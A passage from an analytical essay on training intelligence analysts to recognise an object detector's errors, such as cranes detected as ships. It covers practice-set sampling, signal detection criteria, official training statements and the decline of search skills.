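Averaging the two changes cancels out the difference in difficulty and gives a gain of about 5.5 points. The same calculation gives about 3 points for real photographs and 8 for AI-generated ones, the reverse of the reported pattern. In the paper's signal detection analysis, which does average the two groups, sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36, with a slight, statistically insignificant shift towards answering "AI-generated". This is good evidence of a real but smaller improvement. Some of it could come from practice on the first 40 images, since every group had the lesson.

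Analysts with no digital forensics experience gained the most, 9.2 points, while those with more than a year gained 2.0. Each of these groups had only about ten people.

The task also differs from checking a detector, because the analysts had no AI aid or time limit and about half of the images were fake. A fault such as a malformed hand can appear in the output of several image generators, whereas the crane error may occur in only one version of one detector. The trial shows that a short lesson can improve analysts' visual judgement, at least for the next half-hour, but it did not test whether they could learn to predict a detector's errors.

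The real photographs in the lesson contained ordinary faults, such as compression marks, so that analysts would not treat every fault as proof of a fake. A lesson on cranes should likewise include images of real ships moored beneath them.

### Building a practice set

Suppose 17 of the 340 harbour detections on the Halvik detector's card were cranes, or one in 20. A trainee who reviews 20 harbour detections chosen at random has this chance of never seeing the error:

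0.95²⁰ = 0.36, or 36 per cent

She would need to review 59 detections to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and 124 to have the same chance of seeing it at least three times. If an error occurs once in 200 detections, she would need to review 598 to have the same chance of seeing it at least once. With real practice images she would probably need more, because errors cluster. Twenty detections from a port without cranes will never include an error involving cranes, however the instructor picks them.

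Instructors therefore need to add examples of the model's errors to practice sets. They might make half of the set lowered cranes and half real ships at similar quays, so that trainees see both false and correct detections within a few minutes. Cassani, Davinroy and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Synthetic Media Detection in Training and Operations*, similarly suggest that instructors insert faked media into surveillance feeds during exercises.

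But a trainee who has spent an hour on a set in which half the "ships" are cranes may expect the same at work. In signal detection terms, she will demand too much evidence before accepting a ship. Take 1,000 harbour detections, 950 of them ships and 50 cranes, and give her a d′ of 2.5. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the rule for the best criterion gives 1.25 for the practice set and about 0.07 for real work:

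| | Criterion learned in practice (1.25) | Criterion for real work (0.07) |
|---|---|---|
| Real ships rejected, of 950 | 100 | 7 |
| Cranes accepted, of 50 | 5 | 24 |
| Total mistakes | 105 | 31 |

The instructor must therefore tell her the true rate, and should probably finish with a session at that rate so she can adjust. The lower criterion is not always right. With these numbers, the stricter one would be best if accepting a crane did 19 times as much harm as rejecting a ship. She makes many mistakes under either criterion, so the course should also teach her when to open an earlier image, which raises d′.

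A half-hour course for the Halvik detector could then run like this:

1. The trainee predicts errors on ten scenes without boxes.
2. She judges 20 detections, half of them errors, and learns the correct answer after each one.
3. She writes a rule for each kind of error, and the instructor corrects any that are too broad or too narrow.
4. The instructor gives the true rate of each error in harbours and in open water.
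5. She predicts errors on ten new scenes from ports that she has not yet seen.

Comparing the analyst's results from the first and last steps shows whether she can now predict the detector's errors in a new place, as long as the two sets of scenes are equally hard or half the class takes the sets in the opposite order.

### What NGA and the Air Force say about training

Official statements mostly describe more general training. Lt. Gen. Michelle Bredenkamp, NGA's director, said in May 2026 that the agency wanted to equip every employee with "AI literacy tools and career pathways", according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'blueprint' coming soon to NGA to help 'operationalize' GEOINT* (2026). She did not say what the tools would teach. NGA also has a course on responsible AI for developers and users.

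*All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a preprint, argues that analysts need basic AI literacy but not the statistical and computing skills of the people who build the tools. At the Halvik quay, though, knowing what this detector confuses with ships would help the analyst more than general AI literacy.

The public material here on the US Air Force consists more of advice to the service than of accounts of its courses. In *Vulnerabilities and Challenges of Integrating AI into Future Air Force Intelligence Systems*, a student paper that does not represent official policy, Air Force major Hart (2020) urged leaders to train intelligence staff to work with "revolutionary but imperfect" AI. Her example is a sensor that highlights anything unusual. If commanders repeatedly order strikes on what it highlights, people may gradually start treating it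 as a threat detector, even though it still highlights anything unusual. Training on false detections would not prevent this mistake, because people are misreading what a correct detection means. A course should therefore also cover what analysts cannot infer from each label.

Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) come closest to the aim of this training in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the Department of the Air Force. They conclude that analysts "can and should anticipate AI failure modes", and that understanding the limits of a system's training data will help them do so. They also advise the department to respect analysts' "tool fatigue" by choosing fewer AI tools and picking ones that fit existing ways of working and need less training support.

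These two pieces of advice conflict. If an analyst uses five detectors and each changes four times a year, a half-hour lesson for every version would take ten hours a year. She may have the time, but twenty separate lessons would do little to relieve her tool fatigue. It would be easier to fit in short lessons that appear in the software she already uses and cover only the errors that an update has added or removed.

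### Fading lessons, new models and lost skills

The gains may not last. Kamali and colleagues tested their analysts immediately after the lesson. They also cite an evaluation of Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The tips improved Americans' judgement by 26.5 per cent at first, but the effect did not persist. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) notes that research on misinformation has mostly neglected long-term effects, and describes plans for a second test after two weeks. Two weeks is still short for an analyst who may meet a given error only once every few months. Occasional alerts with known answers could refresh her memory and show the team when a lesson has worn off.

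Models may also change faster than courses. Troops can train a detector with GAMBLER in hours or days, which is too little time to write a conventional course. Part of the method in the traffic-light study could be fast enough, since software found the groups of images and wrote the descriptions. But the method also needed labelled images and records of people's decisions, which a new detector will not have. Until it has them, the troops can learn only what the training set left out. For established detectors, the agency could hold back each update until the developers had listed its new errors and analysts had practised on them.

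The loss of search skill is harder to deal with, because the analyst needs that skill to catch the detector's errors. If she looks only where the boxes are, she gets less practice at finding unmarked ships and at noticing what is normal for a port. Arthur and colleagues raised the same concern about analysts who examine fewer images. Warren and colleagues recommended that the Air Force plan for this kind of skill loss, possibly by building datasets for training analysts. Neither group measured how quickly the skill declines.

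Regular searches without the detector are the obvious remedy. At ten seconds a tile, half an hour a week would cover 180 tiles, or between six and seven square kilometres. Most of those tiles would contain no ships, so the instructor would have to include some with known ships and tell analysts how much more common ships are in the exercise than at work.

The same sessions could show whether the skill is declining, but only if they include enough ships. If an analyst finds 30 of 40 ships, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 86 per cent, so a fall of ten points would be hard to see. A team would have to combine results from several analysts over several months to detect such a fall.
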